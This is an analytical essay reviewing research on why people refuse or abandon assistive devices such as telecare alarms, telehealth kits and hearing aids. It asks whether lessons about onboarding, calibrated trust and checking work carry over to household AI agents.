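Hirani, Beynon and colleagues (2014), in *The effect of telecare on the quality of life and psychological well-being*, measured how people in the trial felt. The telecare group scored higher on mental quality of life (43.7 against 40.5), which Hirani and colleagues call a small effect. Mental quality of life was the only one of six outcomes on which the groups clearly differed, and more than a third of participants did not return the 12-month questionnaire. Telecare did not reduce anxiety, which is surprising because services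 often recommend it for peace of mind. Hirani and colleagues suggest that it may have reassured people while also reminding them that they were frail.

On this evidence, someone who refused a set of sensors usually gave up little. The trial can't show the same for pendant alarms, because it tested what the sensors added to usual care, and people in the usual-care group could have alarms too. Most people who go without an alarm also lose nothing, but a few may lose a great deal, and an average can hide their losses.

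People who refused telehealth may have given up more. *Effect of telehealth on use of secondary care and mortality* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2012) reports on the telehealth part of the trial. The headline results included 45% lower mortality and 20% fewer emergency admissions, according to *Impact of At-Home Telemonitoring on Health Services Expenditure and Hospital Admissions*. But emergency admissions had risen in the usual-care group early in the trial, and Steventon and colleagues thought the way the trial recruited people might have contributed to the rise.

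In one trial, telehealth did not improve patients' quality of life. Telecare Aware's *Effect of telehealth on quality of life* quotes the researchers' conclusion that fears of psychological harm were "unfounded for most patients". This partly counts against people who refused because they expected the readings to make them anxious. But the patients in the trial had agreed to try telehealth, and those who dreaded it most had probably stayed out.

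### Refusals that rest on mistakes

The main objection to the fourth view is that many people misunderstand what they are refusing. A man in Newham, who spoke English as a second language, declined telehealth because he thought he would have to type and use the internet, though it required neither. Others in the study made the same mistake, even after a staff member had visited them at home to explain the equipment.

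The visits help explain why. Staff often had to make eight or nine a day. They showed people a laminated card with pictures, and sometimes a blood pressure monitor. People looked blank when staff used words like "broadband" and "Bluetooth". One patient who heard that the unit used an internet connection seemed to think she could look things up on it.

Sanders and colleagues also telephoned 42 people who had stayed out of the trial and didn't want an interview. Eleven said they did not need or want the equipment, and eight had not understood what it was or why they were being offered it. The numbers are too small to give a rate, but they suggest that considered refusals and refusals based on misunderstanding are both common.

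Stigma complicates the matter because people can be right to expect it. RACGP's *Stigma silencing patients with hearing loss* describes an online survey of more than 600 people in Australia, Britain and the United States, in which almost 60% of those with hearing loss said that others had laughed at or joked about it. RNID's *New research finds 1 in 3 would try and hide hearing aids* (2024) reports that 34% of 2,768 members of the public polled in Britain said they would try to hide a hearing aid if they needed one.

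In EuroTrak UK 2025, the British Irish Hearing Instrument Manufacturers Association, whose members sell hearing aids, asked people with hearing loss why they didn't have one. The sample included 567 people without aids, according to Lee's *A Mindset Issue*. The most common reason was that they heard well enough in most situations, The Hearing Review reports in *10 reasons people still aren't getting hearing instruments*. Discomfort came second, at 63%, while 52% said they couldn't afford an aid and 51% said they would be embarrassed to wear one.

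The association's chairman calls this a "mindset issue" shaped by stigma, "whether people realize it or not". That explanation doesn't account for people who hear well enough. The survey can't distinguish between a woman with mild hearing loss who manages perfectly well and one who has stopped going to parties because she can't follow the conversation. Manufacturers have an obvious interest in assuming that both need a hearing aid.

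Refusing because of cost is more likely to be a mistake. The NHS supplies 69% of hearing aids in the UK for free, according to BIHIMA, the manufacturers' association. Some of the 52% may have wanted a private model, but others probably didn't know they could get a hearing aid for free.

The 51% figure for embarrassment is far higher than the 3% of Americans with unworn hearing aids who mentioned stigma in Kochkin's survey. The two surveys covered different groups. Kochkin's respondents already owned hearing aids, and the people most put off by embarrassment may never get them. The British respondents could also give several reasons, so embarrassment was not necessarily the deciding one for half of them.

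Some refusals may also end in serious harm. Rose, another interviewee in the Sheffield study, had a mother who refused telecare. Her mother fell in the kitchen, nobody found her until the next day, and she died in hospital four days later. Rose wondered whether the delay had contributed to her death. Nobody can know whether it did, or whether her mother would have managed to press an alarm.

People who wait may also lose the chance to choose. Bentley and colleagues point out that many people see telecare as a last resort and put off deciding until a crisis. By then relatives may decide for them, at a time when it is hard to learn how anything new works. Someone who refuses an alarm to protect her independence may therefore have less say later about whether she gets one.

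### Telling an informed refusal from an avoidable one

A refusal is avoidable if the person would change their mind once the provider corrected a mistake or removed an obstacle within its power. Four questions would help a provider find out. They follow from the cases above but are untested, and they apply equally to someone who has stopped using a device.

1. Can the person describe what the device would do, what they would have to do, and what it would cost? The man who expected to type could not.
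2. Would they still refuse if the provider changed what they object to? Lily should see the wrist alarm before anyone records her answer as final. If she still says no, the provider has learned that the pendant wasn't the obstacle.
3. What will they do instead about the problem the device was meant to solve? "I'll ring the nurse" is a good answer if the nurse is still available. Joyce's answer was a phone that she no longer carried.
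4. What would make them think again? Joyce could name two events, although an earlier sign, such as trouble getting up from a chair, would be safer than waiting for a bad fall.

The first two questions show whether the refusal is avoidable. The other two help the person plan for going without the device, but the person should be free to refuse without a good answer to either. The provider should correct any mistakes, offer the changes it can make, and raise the subject again if the person's circumstances change, but it should not keep asking until the person agrees.

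Someone with dementia may be unable to answer the first question no matter how well the provider explains. The provider then has to find out whether the person can make this decision, and neither set of interviews helps much with that. But when someone can decide, a bad outcome does not show that refusing was a mistake, and Rose's mother may have known exactly what she was refusing and why.

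## Does negotiated, repeated onboarding lead to better-placed trust and less misuse?

People can keep a device for years and still use it badly, so a low rate of abandonment doesn't show that they rely on it at the right times. Negotiated onboarding might also reduce misuse, if discussing a device with people at the start and again later leads them to trust it about as much as they should.

There is some evidence that onboarding conversations help people learn what the others in the home want. The evidence that they change how people rely on a machine is much weaker. Repeating them may do little unless people also find out when the machine was wrong.

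### Three problems that people call misuse

Over-reliance, disuse and unintended use have different causes, so an agreement that prevents one may do nothing about the others.

Suppose a council fits movement sensors in an old man's flat, and his daughter, who used to look in every day, starts coming twice a week. *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2022) lists reduced human contact and hands-on care among the risks of monitoring, but doesn't measure how often families cut back. Whether the daughter is over-relying on the sensors depends on what her visits were for. If she only came to see that he was up and about, the sensors may be enough. But they won't show her that he has stopped opening his post, and she may never have realised she was checking for that.

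The best figures on disuse come from Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*. They followed 110 people aged over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year and recorded 265 falls. In 143 of these, the person was alone and couldn't get up without help. The person had an alarm, either a pendant or a call bell, in 141 of those falls, but didn't use it to get help in 113 (80%). In 38 of the 141 falls, the person was on the floor for more than an hour, and in 37 of these they had not used the alarm.

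The 80% figure overstates the problem with pendants. Sixty-two of the 113 falls happened in care homes and other institutions, where staff were likely to come by anyway. In ordinary homes the figure was still 78% (28 of 36 falls). People with severe cognitive impairment had about eight times the odds of a long spell on the floor, so some of them may not have remembered the alarm or been able to work it. Of 28 falls in which people did use an alarm, only one or perhaps two led to an hour or more on the floor. But those who managed to call for help may have been in a better state to begin with.

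Few of the reasons people gave for not using the alarm had much to do with trusting it too little. One person had taken the pendant off for bed, fell while undressing, couldn't reach the bedside table, and lay there until someone delivered a newspaper the next morning. Another wanted to get up unaided. A woman who fell on the pavement outside her flat did doubt the alarm. She assumed it wouldn't work in the street, so she didn't try it.

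One woman fell in her bathroom while wearing her alarm but didn't press it because she was afraid of being taken into hospital. She seems to have believed that the alarm would bring help, so demonstrating the button again would not have changed her mind. A conversation about what the responders would do might have, if the service could promise to help her up and let her decide whether to go to hospital.

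### When unintended use shows that the purpose was wrong

A widow might press her alarm pendant most evenings because she wants to talk to the operator, although her son and the alarm service had agreed that it was for falls. She isn't trusting the alarm too much or too little, and she may even be safer than her neighbours, since pressing it so often means she is wearing it and knows it works.

One call in a bad week wouldn't show that the agreed purpose was wrong, but a month of calls would suggest that her son and the service had planned for the problem that worried them and never asked about hers. The service could arrange for a volunteer to ring her at eight rather than turn the alarm into a chat line, because her calls could delay an answer to someone who has fallen. If she then stops pressing the button, she has the company she wanted and the alarm can go back to being for falls.

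Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025) describe a case of unintended use in *It feels like hard work trying to talk to it*. They put a medication assistant into seven American homes for 20 weeks. Each home had an older person with mild cognitive impairment and a husband, wife or daughter who helped with their care. At set times, a Google Home speaker asked whether the older person had taken their pills. The assistant followed a script and was far less capable than the agents of late 2026.

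The designers had planned for people to answer the assistant's questions, but the households also wanted to ask it questions. One carer asked whether her husband had taken his blood pressure pill that morning, and got an error message. Of 844 exchanges, 324 (38%) broke down, and in 220 of those the assistant couldn't recall something from earlier. The assistant was designed to give reminders, but the couples wanted a record of their medication, partly because their doctors asked about it.

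This happened even though all the participants had taken part in focus groups and design sessions before the team installed anything. Perhaps nobody thought to ask for a record until they had the assistant at home, or perhaps they did ask and the team couldn't build one. In the first case, even a good conversation at the start would have missed what people wanted, and the household would have needed another after a few weeks of use.

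### The argument in three steps

The case for negotiated, repeated onboarding depends on three claims.

1. When people negotiate, they find out what each of them expects of the device.
2. When someone corrects a mistaken expectation, people rely on the device differently.
3. When people return to the subject, their expectations stay correct as the device and their lives change.

The first could be true without the others. A family might understand each other's wishes and still believe everything the device tells them. Negotiation could still be worthwhile because it is fairer to the person the rest of the family wants to monitor, but it wouldn't make anyone's trust better placed.

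### Does negotiation reveal what people expect?

The best evidence on the first step comes from Let's Talk Tech, a web tool for someone with early dementia and the relative or friend who supports them. Clara Berridge and her team at the University of Washington modelled it on tools for planning medical care in advance. The person with dementia and their supporter go through it together, without a professional, and consider four kinds of technology: location trackers, home sensors, web cameras, and companion robots that hold conversations.

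For each one, they read about what it does and its main risks and benefits, and talk about how they feel. The person with dementia then records whether they would want it, refuse it, or accept it on conditions such as being able to pause it for privacy. The tool also offers alternatives, so that refusing a camera doesn't seem to mean refusing help. At the end the pair get a written summary, which they can edit later.

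Twenty-nine pairs completed the pilot in Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2023), *Preliminary Efficacy of Let's Talk Tech*. Afterwards, the care partners knew more about the other person's preferences, felt better prepared to make decisions, and reported more mutual understanding. The improvements were medium to large. This supports the first step fairly directly, since people should come out of a negotiation knowing what the other person wants.

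The pilot had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice. All the pairs lived together, and all but one were couples. A daughter who lives an hour away might have more to learn, or might be less willing to ask. Berridge and colleagues cite an earlier study of Meals on Wheels recipients, in which most of the adult children expected to involve their parents only minimally in such decisions. The adult children also underestimated how well their parents could understand the technology.

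The person with dementia may gain less than the care partner. *Pilot Study of a Self-Administered Advance Planning Tool for Technology Use* (Berridge, Turner and Liu, 2022) reports that several improvements were larger for care partners. *Let's Talk Tech* (Berridge, 2024) reports that the people with Alzheimer's disease improved their understanding of only two of the four kinds of technology. They did have written summaries of their wishes, which participants wanted to share with others involved in their care. This led to a follow-up study, *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2025).

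The pilot doesn't show how people rely on a device, because it measured understanding, preparedness and satisfaction, and nobody in it had to decide whether to trust a sensor reading. A randomised trial of 120 pairs is now under way, with the last survey three months after the first, according to TrialX, a website that lists clinical trials. It won't fill this gap either, because DecenTrialz's *The "Let's Talk Tech" Tool to Support Decision Making About Technology Use* describes the outcome as how prepared and confident people feel about their decisions. The trial also compares a single session using the tool with no intervention, so it can't show what a second or third conversation would add.

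### Do corrected expectations change reliance?

There are good reasons to expect negotiated, repeated onboarding to lead to better-placed trust and less misuse. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), a review of earlier research, reports that unmet expectations easily led to distrust, frustration and disuse. Design guides such as *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) therefore recommend telling new users both what a product can do and what it can't.

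The most relevant experimental support comes from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). In the experiment, 240 people worked on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, and decided each time whether to accept an AI's answer or do the task themselves. Their choice depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI to be. If beliefs drive reliance, correcting them should change how much people rely on the AI. But the participants formed their beliefs by watching the AI succeed and fail, and a warning before they start may have much less influence.

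Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested such warnings in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* They built a mock email program with an assistant that highlighted meeting requests and was set to be right only half the time. New users typically expected it to be right about 75% of the time. Some then saw a gauge showing that the assistant was 50% accurate, but they still expected about 68%. People who got a different introduction expected about 79%. The gauge brought expectations closer to the assistant's true accuracy, but closed less than half the gap.

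In a second experiment, people handled 20 emails with the assistant's help. Some first saw the gauge, a few examples of how the assistant worked, or a slider for adjusting it. In one version, the assistant's mistakes were mostly missed requests. People who had seen an introduction to this version were more satisfied and more willing to accept it than those who hadn't, with acceptance averaging 5.2 rather than 4.6 on a seven-point scale. In the other version, the assistant mostly highlighted sentences that weren't requests, and the introductions made no difference.

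Accepting an assistant and being satisfied with it are different from relying on it. Kocielnik and colleagues also measured how accurately and quickly people dealt with the emails, and the introductions changed neither. They may simply have made people more content with an assistant that was wrong half the time. Similarly, in the hearing aid trials, extra support eased the troubles of hearing loss but didn't clearly make people wear their aids for longer. However, people in the email study looked at the introductions for only about 15 seconds on average, so a proper conversation might do more.

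Newer experiments do measure reliance, by comparing how often people accept an AI's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 of them and concluded that people's ratings of their trust in AI do not show whether they rely on it appropriately. A person may report high trust in a system only because it agrees with them.

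Attempts to improve reliance have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect. The count is a rough guide, because some of the negative entries concern factors such as task difficulty, which isn't a way of introducing an AI. The methods that helped included getting a second opinion and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think for themselves before they accept the advice. Telling people how uncertain the AI was had no effect. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people became better at telling good suggestions from bad when the AI asked them questions, while detailed explanations did little.

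The methods that worked made people stop and think about a particular piece of advice. Onboarding usually takes place days or months before there is any advice to consider. A household might benefit more from requiring the agent to ask "Have you compared this with last year's quote?" before it renews the insurance than from a long talk about insurance in January. That is a guess. Twenty of the 22 studies used people without expertise in the task, many of them paid online participants with little to lose from a wrong answer. A family with its own money at stake may remember what it agreed during onboarding.

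### Does repetition keep expectations correct?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that whether experience with an agent teaches people how far to trust it depends on whether they learn the right answers. In its experiments, people first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. The assistant had a record of arguing for correct answers with some participants and for wrong answers with others.

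When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they went along with the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Repeated conversations alone had not helped them learn which assistant to trust. Reliance also tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, so a household's first problem with a new agent may well be trusting it too much.

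These were five short conversations about questions that people found hard, so a family that lives with an agent for a year will have more evidence to judge it by. But the family will notice some mistakes much more easily than others. If the agent orders the wrong milk, somebody finds out at breakfast. If it leaves a receipt out of an insurance claim, the insurer pays less and the family may never know why. A monthly chat about how the agent is doing would only bring up the mistakes the family had noticed. To find missing receipts, someone has to compare the paperwork with what the agent sent.

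Even with feedback, people learn slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared how participants changed their beliefs with Bayes' rule, a formula for how far new evidence should change a belief. People changed their minds in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have. Suppose a family believes its agent gets 90% of jobs right, as firmly as if it had seen 18 of 20 jobs go well. It then checks the agent's work on ten insurance claims and finds six correct. That makes 24 successes in 30 jobs, so the family should now expect 80%. If it changed its mind only half as much, it would expect about 85%, while the agent's true rate for claims may be nearer 60%.

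Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. This makes some sense when two tasks are alike, but skill at grammar is poor evidence of skill at planning a trip. At home, six months of perfect grocery orders could make a family too confident in an agent's handling of its first insurance claim. If the family asks only "Do we still trust it?" when reviewing the agent, that would encourage this mistake, while asking about each task separately might reduce it.

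The medication study shows how satisfaction can hide such problems. After the first four weeks, participants gave the assistant an average usability score of 85 out of 100, which is very good, although it broke down in 38% of exchanges over the full 20 weeks. They may have liked it because the basic reminders worked, and a usability score doesn't measure whether they believed it at the right times. Mathur and colleagues noticed that some participants often questioned a reminder, especially when it conflicted with their own memory, while others assumed it was always right, although both groups could have checked by looking in the pillbox.

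The same study includes a small example of a review that worked. From the first four weeks of use, the designers learned that some people took their pill as soon as they were reminded. The script had no reply for this, so the designers added one. They could do this because they had a record of what people had said to the assistant, which most families won't have unless the agent keeps one.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole argument in people's homes. A good trial would give every household the same agent and ask half of them to agree on its tasks and review its record once a month. The researchers would plant a few harmless errors, then count how many each group caught and how often each group redid work that was already right.

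### When to check an agent's work

Trust is easier to get right when it leads to a definite decision, such as whether to check the agent's work. A simple rule is to leave a task unchecked only if the error rate multiplied by the harm from an error is less than the effort of checking.

Suppose an agent books train tickets. A wrong booking costs $60 to fix, and checking a booking takes a few minutes, which the family values at $2. If 2% of bookings are wrong, not checking costs an average of $1.20 per booking, so checking isn't worth it. If 5% are wrong, the average loss is $3, and the family should check. The break-even error rate is about 3.3%.

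The table applies the rule to several tasks, with invented figures.

| Task | Error rate | Cost of an error | Average loss if unchecked | Cost of a check | Check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery order | 2% | $10 | $0.20 | $2 | No |
| Train booking | 2% | $60 | $1.20 | $2 | No |
| Train booking after an update | 5% | $60 | $3.00 | $2 | Yes |
| Rent payment | 0.5% | $1,500 | $7.50 | $2 | Yes |
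| Insurance claim | 40% | $200 | $80.00 | $10 | Yes |

The agent is more reliable with the rent than with any other task in the table, yet the family should check the rent and not the groceries. No single level of trust across all tasks can produce that result. If the family skips checking any task the agent gets right at least 98% of the time, it will check neither. If it demands more than 99.5%, it will check the rent but also spend $2 checking each grocery order to save 20 cents.

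In the third row, a decision that was right in March can be wrong in April because the agent now makes more mistakes, even though nothing about the family or the price of train tickets has changed. An update can also make an agent better, and then the family can stop some of its checks.

The family doesn't know the error rate, but it could check the first 20 bookings after each update, which would cost $40. If the error rate had jumped to 20%, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 20 would be wrong. If it had risen only to 5%, there is a 36% chance that all 20 would be fine and the family would miss the increase. Missing it would cost little, because leaving a booking unchecked at a 5% error rate costs only $1 more on average than checking it. The family therefore doesn't need to know the exact rate when it is near the break-even point, as long as it notices large changes.

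The rule also assumes that a check catches every error. If it catches only four in five, checking a train booking is worthwhile only when more than about 4.2% of bookings are wrong. And the rule relies on averages, which are a poor guide when one error would do lasting damage. A family with $300 in the bank can't absorb the loss of a $1,500 payment, however rare such losses are. A double dose of medicine may do serious harm and checking the pillbox takes seconds, so it is worth checking even if the reminders are nearly always right.

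People already seem to weigh effort roughly this way. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a cost-benefit account of over-reliance in which people lean less on an AI's suggestion when checking it takes less effort than doing the task themselves. Raees and Papangelis add that people are less likely to over-rely when a mistake would matter to them, as with an email to their boss. Making checks easier may therefore reduce over-reliance more than another warning would. If the agent put a booking's date, price and refund terms on one screen, a check might cost 50 cents, and checking would be worthwhile even at an error rate of 1%.

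Negotiation can help a family set the rule for what to check, because the harm from a mistake and the work of checking differ from person to person. A son may think a hospital appointment at the wrong time takes one phone call to fix, but his mother, who has to take two buses to get there, could lose a whole day. If he sets the rule alone, he will probably leave her appointments unchecked. The checking may also fall to the person who already does most of the caring. One carer in the medication study said of the assistant that "it feels like another thing I have to manage". The family can't work out through discussion how often the agent gets appointments wrong, so they also need a record of its mistakes.

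The form of that record may matter too, especially for older people. In a Georgia Tech-led study, Niharika Mathur and her team interviewed 23 older adults who lived alone and used voice assistants such as Alexa. The participants were more willing to trust explanations based on their past conversations with the assistant, their activity around the home, or conditions such as the weather and indoor temperature. They reacted badly to confidence scores, and if an assistant said it was 92% confident, they wanted to know what that was based on.

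The team interviewed people about what they trust but didn't test whether they accept good advice and reject bad. Raees and Papangelis note that explanations have often made over-reliance worse, so an explanation that older people find convincing could also persuade them to follow a mistaken reminder. A count from the household's own records, such as "one of the last 20 bookings was wrong", would at least answer the question about the 92%. Researchers could test fairly inexpensively whether it would also lead people to check the right bookings.

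## Do lessons from devices carry over to AI agents?

The case for applying lessons from devices to AI agents rests on an analogy. People gave up hearing aids, alarms and telehealth kits because the equipment didn't suit them, because nobody helped them get used to it, because it required work from relatives who hadn't been asked, or because they had good reasons not to want it. A household AI agent has to fit into the same homes and the same people's routines, so families will probably stop using agents for similar reasons, and similar remedies should help.

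A difference between agents and assistive devices matters only if it affects the reason a lesson held for devices. A return visit after two weeks helps because people discover problems by using a thing, and this should be true of agents as well as pendant alarms. But an unwanted agent may not be as harmless as a hearing aid left in a drawer, which is harmless only because it does nothing there, since the agent may still be working.

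### What happened with voice assistants

Voice assistants are a useful test of the analogy between assistive devices and AI agents because they fall between the two. Amazon's Alexa, which people talk to through an Echo speaker, does many jobs, as an agent does, but for most of its history it followed fairly fixed commands. If people abandon Echos for the same reasons they abandon assistive devices, that supports the analogy.

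Lessons from devices account quite well for how people use AI agents. *Alexa is a Toy* (Trajkova and Martin-Hammond, 2020) reports on focus groups with 38 people in a retirement community with sites in and around Washington. Of the 36 who had volunteered to try an Echo and had owned it for at least a year, seven used it every day, 24 used it a little, and five had given it up.

The most common complaint was that the Echo did nothing its owners really needed, since they could already check the weather on a phone. The product was a poor match for what they wanted to do. Others disliked asking a machine for things they could do themselves, as the fourth view would predict. Several had trouble with the person they lived with. One man's wife had the Echo moved from the bedroom to his study because she worried about privacy, and one woman switched hers on only when her husband was out.

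A newer study had a much better result. In *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone*, Tang, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) put Echo Dots, a small version of the speaker, into the homes of 13 older adults in the American Midwest who lived alone and had never used a voice assistant. The researchers installed each speaker, coached its owner through basic commands, left a troubleshooting sheet, and checked in every week. After eight weeks, 11 of the 13 said they were totally comfortable with the speaker or had begun to rely on it.

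The weekly help may explain the difference, which would support the second view. Participants insisted that they couldn't have set up the speaker themselves, and one said she had only really got into using it in the last few weeks. A clinic that assessed her after the first month might have recorded her as a failure. But these people lived alone, so nobody else at home could object to the speaker, and eight weeks may be too short for the novelty to wear off. Without a comparison group, the study can't separate these explanations.

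In the University of Michigan's *Alexa, set the alarm for me to take my medication*, the residents studied in a long-term care community all used Alexa at least twice a day after a year or more. Their training had encouraged them to explore what it could do. The study looked at people who had used Alexa for at least a year, so it may have missed those who gave up early.

People can also be comfortable with a machine without understanding it. Despite the coaching and weekly check-ins, one man in the Echo Dot study didn't realise that his phone calls to his daughter went through Alexa until she told him.

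### An agent has no single purpose

An audiologist can ask whether a hearing aid suits a patient because both know what it is for. The same question is harder to ask about an agent that can order food, chase a refund and write to the school, because it may suit a family very well for one job and be useless for another.

The advice to choose very carefully at the start is weaker for AI agents than for devices, because a family can change which tasks it gives an agent. A wheelchair that is too wide for the bathroom door stays too wide, but a family whose agent is bad at insurance claims can still use it for groceries.

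It makes another part of the matching view more important, which is finding out what people want to do. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which could carry out tasks on a subscriber's computer, such as buying the ingredients for a dinner party. The Information reported in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* that four million paying subscribers used it each week at its peak, around its launch, but fewer than one million did a few months later. Someone who knew the project said people didn't quite know what to do with it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that it had problems with speed, reliability and security, so the unclear purpose was probably not the only cause of the decline.

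An agent can also take on jobs that nobody chose it for. A hearing aid only helps with hearing, but a woman who gets an agent to sort her email may be letting it pay her bills a few months later. She may never have asked whether it is as good at bills as at email, and the experiments by Biswas and colleagues suggest that people carry some of their confidence from one task to the next. Settling what an agent is for may therefore guard against over-reliance as well as abandonment, whereas for most devices it guards only against abandonment.

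### Updates change what people have learned

Most devices change little after they arrive. A man who learns that his hearing aids whistle when he wears a hat will still be right about that next year, but what he learns about an agent in September may be out of date by December. Dots, for example, gained a way to sign in to websites and a wallet for purchases within about nine weeks of their launch.

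Scherer and Galvin wrote that one assessment isn't enough for people whose needs change. The lesson applies even more to an AI agent, because the product changes as well.

An update can drive people away. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* reports that ChatGPT's growth slowed in the autumn of 2025 after users reacted badly to a new model, GPT-5, although competition was also increasing.

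An update can also remove the reason somebody stopped. A woman who gave up an agent in October because it kept misreading her calendar might find that it reads it correctly in December. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), which tracks the use of chatbots on phones, found that about a quarter of the people who had stopped using them came back each month. The data don't show why, and most of those who returned used the apps only lightly. But many people clearly don't stop for good, so a household that has turned down an agent has more reason to reconsider than one that has turned down a walking frame.

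### An agent that nobody uses may still be working

An unused hearing aid wastes money and leaves its owner hearing badly, but it can't do anything else. An agent that its owner no longer opens may still have access to her inbox, calendar and bank card until someone revokes it. If she once told it to renew the car insurance without asking her, it could accept a price £200 higher than last year's, and she might not notice until she read her bank statement.

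Giving up an AI agent safely takes more work than giving up a device. When someone stops using a device for a good reason, the provider often only has to collect it. Walter's telehealth kit sat unused in his house for about a year, which was wasteful but not dangerous. Someone who stops using an agent, even for a good reason, has to disconnect the accounts and cancel any recurring tasks. If a household simply drifts away from its agent, the agent keeps running unsupervised.

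Telecare sensors are a closer parallel to AI agents here than hearing aids are, because they keep reporting on people who have forgotten the sensors are there. Unlike a movement sensor, though, an agent can also buy things.

It is also hard to tell from outside who has stopped using an agent. According to company data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, more than four million people used Muse each week soon after its launch, but only a little over three million gave it at least one prompt. The others may have been reading its suggestions, or it may have been finishing jobs they had set earlier, so some may have been paying close attention and others almost none.

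### An agent can do some of its own follow-up

Munro and colleagues think many people with sore ears or whistling hearing aids never go back to the clinic. An agent doesn't have to wait for its owner to complain. After it books a dentist's appointment, it can ask whether the time was convenient, and the owner can reply in a sentence. The case for early follow-up is stronger for agents because an extra question costs almost nothing, while a clinic has to pay someone to phone each patient.

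Some agents already ask many questions while they work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, its agent for writing software. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About a third of the time it stopped, it offered a choice between approaches. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may still ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

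But correcting a machine in words can go wrong. One participant in the Echo Dot study asked for the news without the financial part and got the financial part anyway. Another said "cancel the alarm" when she should have said "turn off the alarm", and lost her recurring alarm. Agents in late 2026 handle ordinary language far better, so exact phrasing is probably a much smaller problem now. But when an agent says "I'll remember that", it doesn't show that the correction will last, so the owner has to check what the agent does next time.

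An agent's own report is also weak evidence that a job went well. If it leaves a receipt out of an insurance claim and doesn't detect the mistake, it will truthfully report that it sent the claim. Its questions can replace some of the phone calls a clinic would make, but not the family's own checks.

### What happened when Moxie's maker closed

An agent that runs on its manufacturer's computers can stop working for every customer on the same day if the manufacturer closes, whereas a hearing aid usually keeps working, at least until it needs a part.

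This happened to Moxie, a small blue robot that the American company Embodied released in 2020. It used an AI model to chat with children, and Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* says Embodied made it with autistic children in mind. It cost $799. At the end of 2024 the company lost its funding and announced it would close. It offered parents a letter to help them explain the news to their children, but no refunds or repairs. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes videos of confused, crying children saying goodbye to the robot, while other customers angrily demanded their money back.

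Embodied then gave owners a way to keep their robots running. In a letter titled *OpenMoxie Release*, it told them that its servers would close by 30 January, and that Moxie would then stop working unless they had installed a final update and set up OpenMoxie, a program that runs at home. The company had no support staff left, so it referred people to a Reddit group and a TikTok video. A parent who was good with computers could perhaps keep the robot working, but other parents needed to know somebody who could help, just as Nadine and Molly needed their sons to adapt their equipment.

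*Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) examines Embodied's announcements and what owners wrote online. It concludes that, because Embodied had not planned how to end the service, parents had to handle the technical work, the explanations and the children's feelings. It also notes that companies often take far more care over how people first meet a social robot than over how they part from it.

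Researchers on assistive devices mostly treat long use as a success. The Moxie robot gives some reason to doubt this, because the children most attached to it had the most to lose if it stopped working. Few families would grieve over losing an agent that pays the gas bill, but after relying on it for two years, they may not remember which bills they have or how to log in to pay them.

A large company is less likely than Embodied to run out of money, but large companies drop products too. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Microsoft's consumer Copilot app lost 84% of its daily users in the United States between March and July 2026, after which Microsoft merged it with its business app. Onboarding for an agent therefore needs to include a plan for managing without the agent, which a hearing aid fitting can mostly leave out.

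### Sign-ups and continued use

The number of people who sign up for an agent doesn't show how many keep using it. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks apps. Americans downloaded Muse more than 10 million times within 40 days of its launch, but only 30% of users were still using it a week after installing it. Meta also spent an estimated 39% of its advertising budget on Muse in the first part of October, and advertising on that scale can persuade a lot of people to install an app they don't particularly want.

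Retention has improved since then. By 4 December, 45% of users stayed for seven days and 37% for 14 days, up from 30% and 23% in September, according to 金融界's *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026), a Chinese report on figures from Sensor Tower and Morgan Stanley. Those rates are about the same as Facebook's. The product may have got better, but its users have also changed. Muse was available only in the United States in September, and by December about 70% of new downloads came from other countries.

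These figures cover two weeks at most, while people can have a hearing aid for years. The only longer-term figures are for chatbots. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (2025), from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, reports that 50% of people who used ChatGPT on a computer were still using it 12 months later, compared with 25% for Google's Gemini. By that measure, people drop chatbots much more readily than hearing aids, which is unsurprising because a chatbot is free to try and needs no fitting.

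### Will people give agents up or rely on them too much?

People who expect families to abandon AI agents can point to ChatGPT Agent, which lost three-quarters of its weekly users, and to the Echo owners who never found an essential use for the device. They think families will try an agent because of the advertising, use it for a few weeks, and go back to doing things themselves, as usually happens with household gadgets. On this view, the remedy would be to help people find one or two jobs that the agent does well.

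The decline of one product doesn't show that people are rejecting agents in general. In July, The Next Web (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate that its two newer agent products together had about 10 million weekly users. Most used Codex, an agent for writing software, but more than a million used it for other work.

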